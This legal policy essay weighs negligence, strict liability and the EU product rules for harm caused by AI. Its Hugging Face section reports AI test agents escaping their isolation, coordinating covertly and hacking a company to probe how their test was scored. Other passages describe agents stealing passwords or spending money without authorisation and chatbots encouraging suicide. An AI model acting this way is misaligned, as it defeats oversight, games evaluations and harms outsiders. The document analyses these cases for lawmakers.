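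At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered this case coordinated with others against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases in all, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Coordination puts one judge in charge of shared pretrial work, such as obtaining documents from the company, but does not determine who is liable. In August, the judge now in charge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' case, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The claims were still open on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

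The plaintiffs' lawyers described eight of the coordinated cases when they asked for coordination. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives their breakdown: five involve a death, and four rely on negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety statute can itself count as a breach. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) filed further suits, one over the suicide of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, and two for adults who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

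Most of these plaintiffs are users or their families. Others have no relationship with the company, and their suits better test whether existing law covers external harm. The estate of a Connecticut woman is suing because her son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes another suit, in which a woman says her ex-boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family and clients. Her case is a small-scale example of intentional misuse, and her injuries are to her reputation and feelings, which negligence law protects less fully than her body or property.

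The suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, raise the issue of foreseeable misuse in court. OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product at all (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). It also says that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

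A duty to warn is also at issue in suits over a mass shooting in Canada. In California, psychotherapists may have to act when a patient makes a credible threat of violence, a duty dating to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies that the same standard applies to it. If a court based such a duty on what the company actually knew, the company could have a reason not to look for dangerous conversations, because it could then say it was unaware of them. More broadly, Ramakrishnan expects tort liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, and concludes that liability without regulation is partly perverse.

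| Suit | Alleged harm | Latest known step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old user | Settlement in January 2026, after the court let most claims proceed |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a 16-year-old user | Coordinated pretrial proceedings in San Francisco |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | A user's killing of his mother | Coordinated pretrial proceedings in San Francisco |
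| Florida State University suits | Deaths and injuries in a shooting | OpenAI's request in November to dismiss the amended claims |
| Canadian shooting suits | Deaths and injuries in a shooting | OpenAI's argument in November against a duty to warn |

*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported the November request in the Florida cases. Anyone drafting a bill should therefore be wary of the claim that courts have already held chatbot companies liable for suicide or violence. The best-known ruling let a case continue, and the parties then settled.

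### What the companies changed

Both companies changed their products after the first suits. Character Technologies added safety features for teenagers, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later, and it withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, two weeks after the order coordinating the California cases.

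The timing suggests that the suits had some effect, but companies faced other pressures at the same time. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about chatbots and children. In October, California passed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to adopt procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets injured people sue over violations. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters that month, although neither the Garcia nor the Raine family had sued it.

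The withdrawal of GPT-4o is even harder to attribute to the lawsuits. OpenAI had removed an overly flattering update to the model in April 2025, four months before the Raines sued. That August it replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, then restored it for paying customers after they complained. When it finally withdrew the model, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The suits may have sped up the decision, but OpenAI had commercial reasons to withdraw the model anyway. Internal documents could settle the question if the plaintiffs obtain them and the court makes them public.

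### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to understand how the test's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

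This is very close to the careless development case. OpenAI owed Hugging Face reasonable care, and a jury would have plenty to consider on whether it breached that duty. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that has sued OpenAI over the incident, alleges that the company disabled the agents' cyber guardrails and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST also says that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards (Atkins, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, 2026).

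But Hugging Face's loss differs from the one in the imagined case. Its machines presumably still work, so its losses are likely to be mostly staff time and the cost of investigating the incident and repairing its systems. Unless a court treats interference with servers or data as property damage, it may apply the economic loss rule and award nothing in negligence. The same rule could bar negligence claims by users whose data the agents obtained.

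Products liability fits the incident badly. It generally applies to commercial sellers, and OpenAI was using the agents in its own test. If OpenAI deliberately disabled their guardrails, that was a choice about how to run the test, not a defect in a product it had put on the market. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the activities that are hard to cover under products liability, along with open-source release and the storage of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A statute that only declares AI models to be products might therefore not help Hugging Face.

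Computer-misuse law fits the loss much better. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act lets the owner of a computer system recover compensation from someone who knowingly accessed it without permission, including the cost of checking whether the intruder altered anything. The difficulty is proving that OpenAI acted knowingly. If OpenAI first learned of the attack a week after it ended, that is good evidence of poor monitoring, which helps a negligence claim, but it also suggests that nobody at the company knew about the access at the time, which hurts the computer-misuse claim. LASST argues that OpenAI's employees or officers actually knew or were wilfully blind.

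LASST also relies on a California law, in effect since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI therefore can't simply blame its agents. But the statute still allows other defences, including arguments about foreseeability and causation, and it doesn't make an agent's conduct proof of what its developer knew. A drafter who wants computer-misuse law to cover runaway agents should state whose knowledge counts, or drop the knowledge requirement for developers who test dangerous capabilities.

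The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a similar problem because it requires intentional access and expressly rules out civil claims for negligent software design.

Hugging Face had not sued when LASST did. The Romanian site Playtech reports in *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* that the company's chief executive said it lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on liability to deter such incidents, because a victim that knew what had happened and who had probably done it still preferred to negotiate.

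LASST was not a victim of the attack, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek injunctions but not damages, and only if they have lost money or property. LASST says it diverted work and resources to deal with the incident, and the California Supreme Court accepted a comparable argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Even if LASST wins, part of the order it wants might not cover another accident, because that part would only forbid OpenAI from *knowingly* accessing other people's computers. But LASST also asks the court to forbid unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm.

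Others want courts to do much more. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved (National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*). In November, non-profits sued five developers to freeze advanced AI development (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). These plaintiffs want something like a licensing system or a ban, and a court would need to find a legal duty that justifies either one.

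OpenAI says it has slowed its development and held back a model since the incident. LASST's suit can't have caused the first slowdown, because OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and LASST didn't sue until 29 September. The company may have feared some other lawsuit, but it also had to worry about its reputation, regulators and a worse accident.

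### The European Union's new product rules

European law settles some of the questions that American courts have left open. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Its definition of a product includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, and the supplier of a model inside someone else's system can be liable for a defective component. A deployer that substantially modifies a system may also count as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

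Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault. The victim has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

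The rules on evidence may help victims of AI most. A claimant who presents enough facts to make their claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants for American negligence law.

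The court also presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect. In technically complex cases, if the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving the claim after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows them to be likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. If a household robot injures a child and neither side's experts can explain its behavior, the family could lose under ordinary rules for lack of proof. Under the directive, it could win by showing that a defect was the likely explanation.

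Companies can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. It could matter a great deal for AI models, which can behave in ways that surprise the whole field. Published safety research would weaken the defence, because it is evidence of what developers could have known.

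The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which could help users who develop delusions. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely economic loss.

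These limits exclude much of the harm in the American cases. The dental clinic could not claim for its ruined computers because it used them for work, and somebody whose bank account an agent had emptied could not claim because the loss would be only economic. Hugging Face would be excluded both because it is a company rather than an individual and because OpenAI's agents caused the harm during an internal test. All of them would have to rely on a member state's national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

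### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims based on fault. It would have left national courts to decide what counted as negligence and which losses a victim could recover. It could therefore have covered victims that were companies as well as individuals and, where national law allowed, discrimination and purely economic loss.

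Under the proposal, courts could have ordered the providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. Courts could also have presumed that a company's fault caused its system's output if the claimant proved that the company broke a duty of care meant to prevent such damage, that this fault probably influenced the output, and that the output caused the damage. For example, a job applicant might have proved that an employer failed to supervise its screening system as the law required. If she also met the other conditions, she would not have had to show how better supervision would have changed the system's decision.

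In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it, and completed the withdrawal later that year. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected and blamed industry lobbying. Claimants would still have had to prove a breach of duty under the proposal, which would not have introduced strict liability. But without it, people harmed by a deployer's carelessness have no common European rules on evidence, and their chances of winning depend on the country in which they sue.

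## Choosing between negligence and strict liability

A legislature writing a liability statute for AI can keep the requirement that victims prove carelessness, make it easier to meet, or drop it. Gabriel Weil would drop it for advanced AI. Ketan Ramakrishnan would keep it but let some victims reach a jury without direct evidence of carelessness.

### The case for strict liability

The law holds tiger owners strictly liable because keeping a tiger is unusual and stays dangerous however careful the owner is. Weil thinks the same is true of developing frontier AI. Developers are building powerful systems that they don't understand, and their techniques for controlling those systems are imperfect.

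Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that American judges often consult, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care, and is not in common usage. Weil thinks training frontier models clearly isn't in common usage, since it takes enormous computing resources, and he expects the main dispute to be about the risk. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favours strict liability, because AI's creators admit they don't know what it can do.

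Ramakrishnan replies that "common usage" will become a problem for Weil's argument as more companies, including foreign ones, build models with dangerous capabilities. This objection matters mainly to judges, because a legislature can impose strict liability whether or not AI meets the Restatement's test. The legislature only needs to decide whether the tiger analogy is a good reason to do so.

Strict liability would also be easier for courts to apply, Weil argues, because they would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care. Negligence requires that decision, which is difficult for frontier AI because researchers are still working out safety practices.

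A negligence plaintiff must also prove that the company's particular lapse caused her injury. Suppose a developer skipped a month of testing and its model later gave her harmful advice. She would have to show that the extra month would have exposed the problem and led the developer to fix or withhold the model. Weil thinks this will be hard to prove because AI models are opaque.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules on causation when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole category of good claims. One of his examples is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a hospital told a woman to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the excess, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease, but the appeals court upheld her family's award. It reasoned that an overdose is negligent because it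 makes such injuries more likely, and that such an injury had followed. But courts don't always relax the rules, and a plaintiff must first show that the defendant was careless.

Weil's other main argument is that strict liability gives developers more reason to find precautions that nobody uses yet. Under negligence, a developer that follows established practices is probably safe from liability, so finding a better one won't reduce its damages. The discovery might cost it money, because courts could expect it to use the new technique from then on. Under strict liability, any precaution that prevents harm also saves the developer money, at least up to the limit of what it can pay. The best precaution might be to keep a model off the market until safety techniques improve.

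Weil used this argument against a proposal Anthropic made in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047. Anthropic suggested that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices and the shortfall contributed materially to the harm. Weil objected that best practices might not be good enough. For example, if a model can help someone attack a power grid, a developer could install state-of-the-art safeguards and still leave the grid poorly protected.

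### Care and activity

Economists distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. He may drive perfectly, but the extra miles put more pedestrians at risk. If he hits one, few judges would let a jury find his choice of route negligent. Under strict liability, he would have to weigh the extra risk against the better view.

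Testing a model is a matter of care for an AI developer, but deciding whether to release it, and whether to a thousand people or a hundred million, looks more like a matter of activity. Weil thinks negligence law is of little use when a model does harm that no known precaution would have prevented, because the plaintiff can't point to anything the developer should have done differently.

Ramakrishnan disagrees, because releasing a model that nobody knows how to make safe can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan adds that juries would have little patience with a developer who said it could not have prevented its model's behaviour, and might even award punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence. OpenAI, for example,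 answered the Raine family's suit by saying it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly.

This is a good reply to the claim that negligence law *cannot* reach the decision to release, but whether it usually will is less clear. A frontier model is useful to millions of people, so it is much harder to condemn than a drug that nobody should take. Ramakrishnan also accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them. Companies have litigated so few of these cases that we can infer little from the absence of a defence. A drafter who prefers negligence could remove the doubt with one sentence in the statute, stating that a developer may breach its duty of care by releasing a model whose remaining risks are unreasonable.

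### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability concerns the benefits that developers can't charge for. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice can break into a crypto wallet and steal the contents. A completely general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay because the novice couldn't have committed the theft without the lessons. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually every court would reject that result.

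He also imagines an assistant that helps doctors and patients with diagnosis. If it invents plainly false information, he thinks it may be fair to hold the developer liable without proof of fault. But if the developer also had to pay whenever a patient died after a plausible but wrong diagnosis, it might decide not to offer diagnosis, and other patients would lose a tool that could have saved them.

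The disagreement is easier to see in symbols. Let b be the profit a developer expects from releasing a model after taking reasonable care, e the benefit to everyone else, and h the expected harm that remains. Society gains from the release if

b + e > h

A strictly liable developer that can pay for the harm will release the model only if its benefit from the release exceeds the harm. Under negligence, if courts don't question the decision to release, the developer will release the model whenever its benefit is greater than zero.

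Suppose, with invented numbers, that the diagnostic assistant would earn its developer $200 million, give other people $400 million in benefits, and cause $500 million of harm. Society would be $100 million better off with it, but under strict liability the developer would lose $300 million and so would withhold it. If the benefit to other people were only $100 million, releasing the assistant would leave society $200 million worse off. Strict liability would rightly prevent that release, while negligence would allow it. Neither rule is always better, because strict liability blocks some models that would benefit society overall and negligence allows some that would cause more harm than benefit.

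A $400 million subsidy of the kind Weil proposes would lead the strictly liable developer in the first example to release its assistant. He thinks we should let developers escape liability for some of the harm they cause only if making them pay would destroy more external benefit than the external harm it prevented, and if we had no more precise way to reward the benefit. Congress already spends billions on subsidies, although he admits that people can dispute how well it targets them.

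Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could calculate the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He points out that even a large subsidy would leave the developer with bad incentives about what the model does after release.

Suppose a user asks a model how much of a common medicine is safe, and that answering earns the developer one cent, gives the average user two dollars of benefit beyond what they pay, and causes 50 cents of expected harm. The answer is well worth giving, but a strictly liable developer would lose 49 cents on each one, so it would train the model to refuse. A general subsidy for developing or releasing the model wouldn't help, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered. The government would have to subsidize useful answers specifically, so it would need to know which answers are useful.

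The same problem could affect which markets a developer enters. Many people who use consumer chatbots have mental health problems, so selling to the public may carry more liability than selling an equally profitable service to businesses. A developer might then stop serving the public even if the public would benefit more. Ramakrishnan concedes that a negligence rule reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it, since a careful company can still lose a case or pay to settle one.

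Weil replies, in part, that customers can pay for the risk through higher prices. A user who gains two dollars from an answer should be willing to pay another 50 cents for it. This works poorly for free chatbots and for subscriptions that charge the same for every question. It also fails when the benefit goes to people who aren't customers, such as the family of a patient who recovers. The objection is therefore strongest for free services and widely shared benefits, and weaker for an expensive agent that a bank buys for its own use.

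Ramakrishnan also cites vaccines, some of which he thinks liability probably drove from the market. Research and production recovered after Congress protected manufacturers. This is some evidence that liability can suppress a very valuable product. However, the manufacturers faced suits under products liability, which is partly based on fault, so the episode doesn't show that strict liability would be much worse than negligence.

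A general-purpose model makes all of this harder, because it can be misused in almost endless ways. The developer of a narrow model that reads X-rays only has to think about how X-ray readings might go wrong. The developer of a general model would have to anticipate thieves, stalkers, terrorists and careless doctors, and an insurer would have trouble pricing the risk. In reply to a related worry, Weil argues that developers can build safeguards against misuse into AI, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. Safeguards can stop a model from writing a computer worm on request, but they are much less useful for the coding tutor, because an honest programmer and a thief may need exactly the same lesson.

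A legislature could instead limit strict liability to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, which would exempt the coding tutor. Ramakrishnan objects that it is hard to say where the list should stop. If an autonomous attack on critical infrastructure counts, finding flaws in sophisticated code might too. This problem seems manageable, since legislatures draw imperfect lines all the time. Ramakrishnan also objects that a dangerous capability may be worth releasing if it helps defenders more than attackers. This objection is more serious, because the developer would pay for the attacks its model made possible and earn nothing for those it prevented.

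### The malfunction rule

Some AI behaviour is so bad that it seems unfair to make the victim investigate how it happened. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the family could probably find evidence of carelessness eventually, but the search would be expensive, and the company could use that expense to get a cheap settlement.

Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, such a family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, but they wouldn't need an expert to identify the missing test or safeguard. The jury could infer carelessness from the chatbot's behaviour, and the developer could argue that it had been careful. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

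This borrows from the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that usually happens only when somebody is careless. Ramakrishnan thinks an egregious malfunction is similarly strong evidence of negligence, because either the developer failed to take a precaution that would have revealed the danger, or it knew of the danger and released the model anyway.

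The rule needs a definition of "malfunction", and Ramakrishnan offers several:

- The model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.
- The model violated a clear safety expectation held by its users or by other people.
- The model acted against its developer's own specific intentions for its behaviour, or against intentions that a careful developer would have had.

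A drafter should choose carefully among these definitions. An agent that steals money would satisfy any of them. But a chatbot that recommends a dangerously wrong dose makes an error that resembles a pharmacist's mistake, which is usually neither a crime nor an intentional tort. A statute that used only the definition based on crimes and intentional torts would leave the patient with an ordinary negligence claim.

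The rule would also help plaintiffs who can't find an expert witness. Many specialists outside the AI companies used to work for them and may still own shares, and organisations that test models need the companies' permission to get access. Ramakrishnan worries that some of these people will be reluctant to testify.

One drawback of strict liability is that plaintiffs might gather less evidence about how companies behave, since they could reach a jury without it. Ramakrishnan thinks they will mostly keep gathering it, because proof of serious misconduct leads to larger awards. The Raines, for example, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week before releasing GPT-4o.

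Under the malfunction rule, a careful developer can still escape liability, so the rule keeps negligence law's advantage for harms too large for a developer to pay for. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can use this to argue for more testing, whereas under strict liability they couldn't promise that testing would provide any legal protection. The rule also doesn't apply to the coding tutor, because a tutor that teaches coding well hasn't malfunctioned.

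But this means it does little for most victims of misuse. It also doesn't fully answer Weil's concern about risks that remain after a developer has done everything reasonable, because the victim gets nothing if the jury believes the developer was careful.

### How drafters have chosen

The AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim against their developers. Claims over design and warnings would depend on reasonable care, but a developer could also be liable for breaking an express warranty or for selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people could sue, and injured people could do so individually or as a class. A developer could defend against the design and warning claims by showing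 that it took reasonable care, but it couldn't rely on terms of service that waive its liability. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, introduced in 2025, comes closer to Weil's view, and he helped design it. It would make developers strictly liable to non-users injured by their AI models. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals strangers' identities and hides what it has done, so the user is blameless, and the victims may be unable to identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

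Under the bill, the victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it. They would also have to prove that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer was thinking, so the bill would let a court presume that the model had the mental state the court would infer in a human who behaved the same way. The developer could rebut that presumption, or argue that a human wouldn't have been liable or that the user should have foreseen the harm, but proving that it had taken care would not be a defense. The legislature ended its 2025 session without passing the bill.

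This strict liability is much narrower than the kind Ramakrishnan attacks. The coding tutor's developer would owe nothing, because teaching someone to code isn't a tort and the thief intended the theft. The diagnostic assistant's developer would owe nothing for a mistake that a careful doctor might have made. In effect, the bill makes the developer liable in the way an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs. Ramakrishnan opposes that approach too, but for other reasons, including the difficulty of applying a human standard of care to a machine. A court might have to decide, for instance, whether to compare a chatbot with a pharmacist or with a well-read friend.

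The most recent of the three is the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It was still draft legislation when Wu reported on it in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) on 7 October. It aims to clarify developers' liability for harm that their agents cause and to make it easier for third parties to sue, so it focuses on external harm, as in Rhode Island. A statute could make suits easier by imposing strict liability, adopting a malfunction rule, or simply extending negligence to strangers' financial losses. A reader can tell which of these a bill like Trahan's would do by checking whether a developer that proves it took reasonable care still has to pay.

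### One wrong dosage answer under four rules

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how many tablets of a common medicine she can take in a day. The label allows four, but the chatbot tells her twelve, and she suffers permanent liver damage. In another version, she mentions a kidney condition and the chatbot recommends three. Many pharmacists would have given the same answer, but three turns out to be too many for her, and she suffers the same injury.

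| Rule | What she must prove | If the answer was twelve | If the answer was three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless, and its carelessness led to her injury | She may win if she finds evidence of poor testing | She probably loses |
| Malfunction rule | The model malfunctioned and injured her | She reaches the jury without more evidence of carelessness | She has an ordinary negligence claim |
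| Products liability | The chatbot is a product, and a defect in it injured her | She has a strong claim if the court treats the chatbot as a product | She probably needs to show that a safer design was feasible |
| Strict liability | The answer caused her injury | She wins | She wins |

Under negligence, the patient who took twelve tablets would ask for the developer's test results on medical questions and look for an expert to explain them. She might learn that the developer never tested dosage answers, or that it knew they were often wrong. If the developer had tested them well and this error was rare, she could lose, even though the answer was absurd.

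Anyone would expect a chatbot not to triple the dose on a label, so the malfunction rule most helps a patient harmed by that error if the rule covers clear safety expectations. She could base her case on the conversation, the label and her medical records. The developer would then present its own test results, and the jury would decide. The rule doesn't help the patient who took three tablets, because an answer that many pharmacists would give isn't a malfunction.

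Under products liability, the jury would look for a better design. The patient might say that the chatbot should have looked up the official label instead of composing an answer from what it learned in training. This approach suits her case well, but it would not if the design was fine and the failure was that employees ignored earlier complaints about wrong doses. Ramakrishnan thinks a jury instructed to consider alternative designs may give too little attention to failures in testing and monitoring. California's rule that a manufacturer must justify a harmful design could help the patient even in the three-tablet case. Under the AI LEAD Act, she would not have to argue over whether a chatbot is a product.

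Strict liability is the simplest rule for both patients. The Rhode Island bill would help neither of them, because they used the chatbot themselves. The bill might help a patient whose nurse had asked the chatbot the question, but the developer would argue that the nurse should have checked the label.

The four rules also give the developer different reasons to let its chatbot answer at all. Under negligence or the malfunction rule, the developer can let the chatbot keep answering if it tests the answers well. Under strict liability, the developer pays for every injury an answer causes, including those that no reasonable test would have prevented. It can avoid that liability by having the chatbot tell users to ask a pharmacist. Some users will guess instead, and a patient who guesses wrong will probably have no claim against the developer under any of these rules.

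## Dividing liability among developers, deployers and users

When an AI model hurts someone, several companies and people have usually been involved in developing, deploying or using it. A liability statute has to specify which of them the victim can sue, and who bears the loss if one of them can't pay. Legal economists often favour holding the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. With AI, that party can change from one stage of a model's life to the next.

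### One model from training to use

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model. A start-up fine-tunes it on bookkeeping records, builds it into a product and runs it as an agent that pays invoices. A wholesaler subscribes, and one of its clerks tells the agent to settle some disputed bills. The agent can't match the figures, so it takes an old password from an email and uses it to enter a system that several suppliers share. It corrupts their records, costing the suppliers $50 million.

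The developer is best placed to see the risk during training, because it chooses the training data and runs the tests that might show the model breaking into systems when it gets stuck. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *GAAIA and Pre Deployment AI Law Preemption* (2026) points out that deployers have no access to the training data or the weights. A fix by the developer protects every customer, whereas thousands of deployers would each have to build their own. The developer is therefore the usual candidate for liability when harm comes from the model's own tendencies. But the advocacy group overstates the point when it claims that all core safety work happens during training, because the developer doesn't decide which passwords the agent can read.

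The start-up knows more about the fine-tuning than the developer, who may not know that the fine-tuned version exists. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to, and the start-up can cheaply repeat the safety tests on its new version. It makes sense to hold the start-up liable for what its changes caused, unless it fine-tuned the model through the developer's own service, where the developer could also have checked the result.

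When the start-up builds the product, it also decides which systems the agent can access and when it must ask permission. A simple requirement that a person approve any login to another company's system would have prevented this loss. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to call an agent defective if it lacked guardrails or didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions. Either company could have left out such a control, so a statute that makes the developer liable for every design defect would sometimes blame the wrong company.

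Once the agent is running, the start-up has the logs and can shut it down, but it may not be able to watch every step. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents' speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). Limits set in advance take less work than constant supervision. OpenAI's Operator agent reportedly spent a user's money without authorisation (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *The Stick the Carrot and the Net*, 2025), and a spending limit would at least have capped the loss. Existing law also points towards liability for whoever runs the agent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

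If a clerk told an AI agent to break into a computer system, he could have prevented the harm simply by not giving that instruction. He is the obvious person to blame, although he probably can't pay for the damage. If he only asked the agent to settle the bills, he had no warning that it would break in. His employer might still share the blame for leaving old passwords in a mailbox that the agent could read.

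### Ways to split the loss

A statute can impose several liability, under which each party pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the whole loss from any responsible party, and that party can then claim contributions from the others.

Suppose a jury finds the developer 70% responsible for the suppliers' $50 million loss and the start-up 30%, making their shares $35 million and $15 million. If both companies can pay, the suppliers recover everything under either several liability or joint and several liability. If the start-up has no assets left, the suppliers recover only $35 million under several liability, but under joint and several liability they can recover the full $50 million from the developer, whose $15 million claim against the start-up is worthless.

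The choice also affects how carefully the developer picks its customers. Suppose checking the start-up's security would cost the developer $400,000 and cut the chance of the accident from 5% to 4%. Expected harm would fall by $500,000, so the check is worth making. A developer that owes only 70% of the loss would skip it, because its expected liability would fall by just $350,000, while one that expects to pay the whole loss would save $500,000 and make the check.

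Joint and several liability can be harsh, because a rich company that was 5% responsible may have to pay the whole bill. Developers might respond by refusing to serve start-ups that can't prove they could pay damages. In ordinary negligence cases, California compromises by making defendants jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as repair bills, but liable only for their own share of the damages for pain and suffering. There is a good case for joint and several liability when strangers are harmed, because they, unlike the developer, did not choose to do business with the start-up.

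The law could also treat a deployer that substantially modifies a model as its developer. Victims could then sue the company that made the dangerous change, under the stricter rules that apply to developers. The definition of "substantially" matters because, if it includes any fine-tuning, a clinic that trains a model on its own appointment notes takes on the liability of a frontier developer. Victims should usually still be able to sue the original developer as well. Otherwise, developers could escape liability by leaving risky changes to companies that can't afford to pay damages.

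Contracts can shift the cost again. Dickinson Wright reports that one major provider's updated commercial terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Suppliers who never agreed to those terms can still sue the provider, but the provider may then be able to argue that its customer must reimburse it. This can work well between two large companies that know which of them can reduce the risk more cheaply. A small start-up can't inspect the model or negotiate the terms, so the contract may leave it with the cost of harm it can't prevent or pay for.

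### The AI Agent Accountability Act

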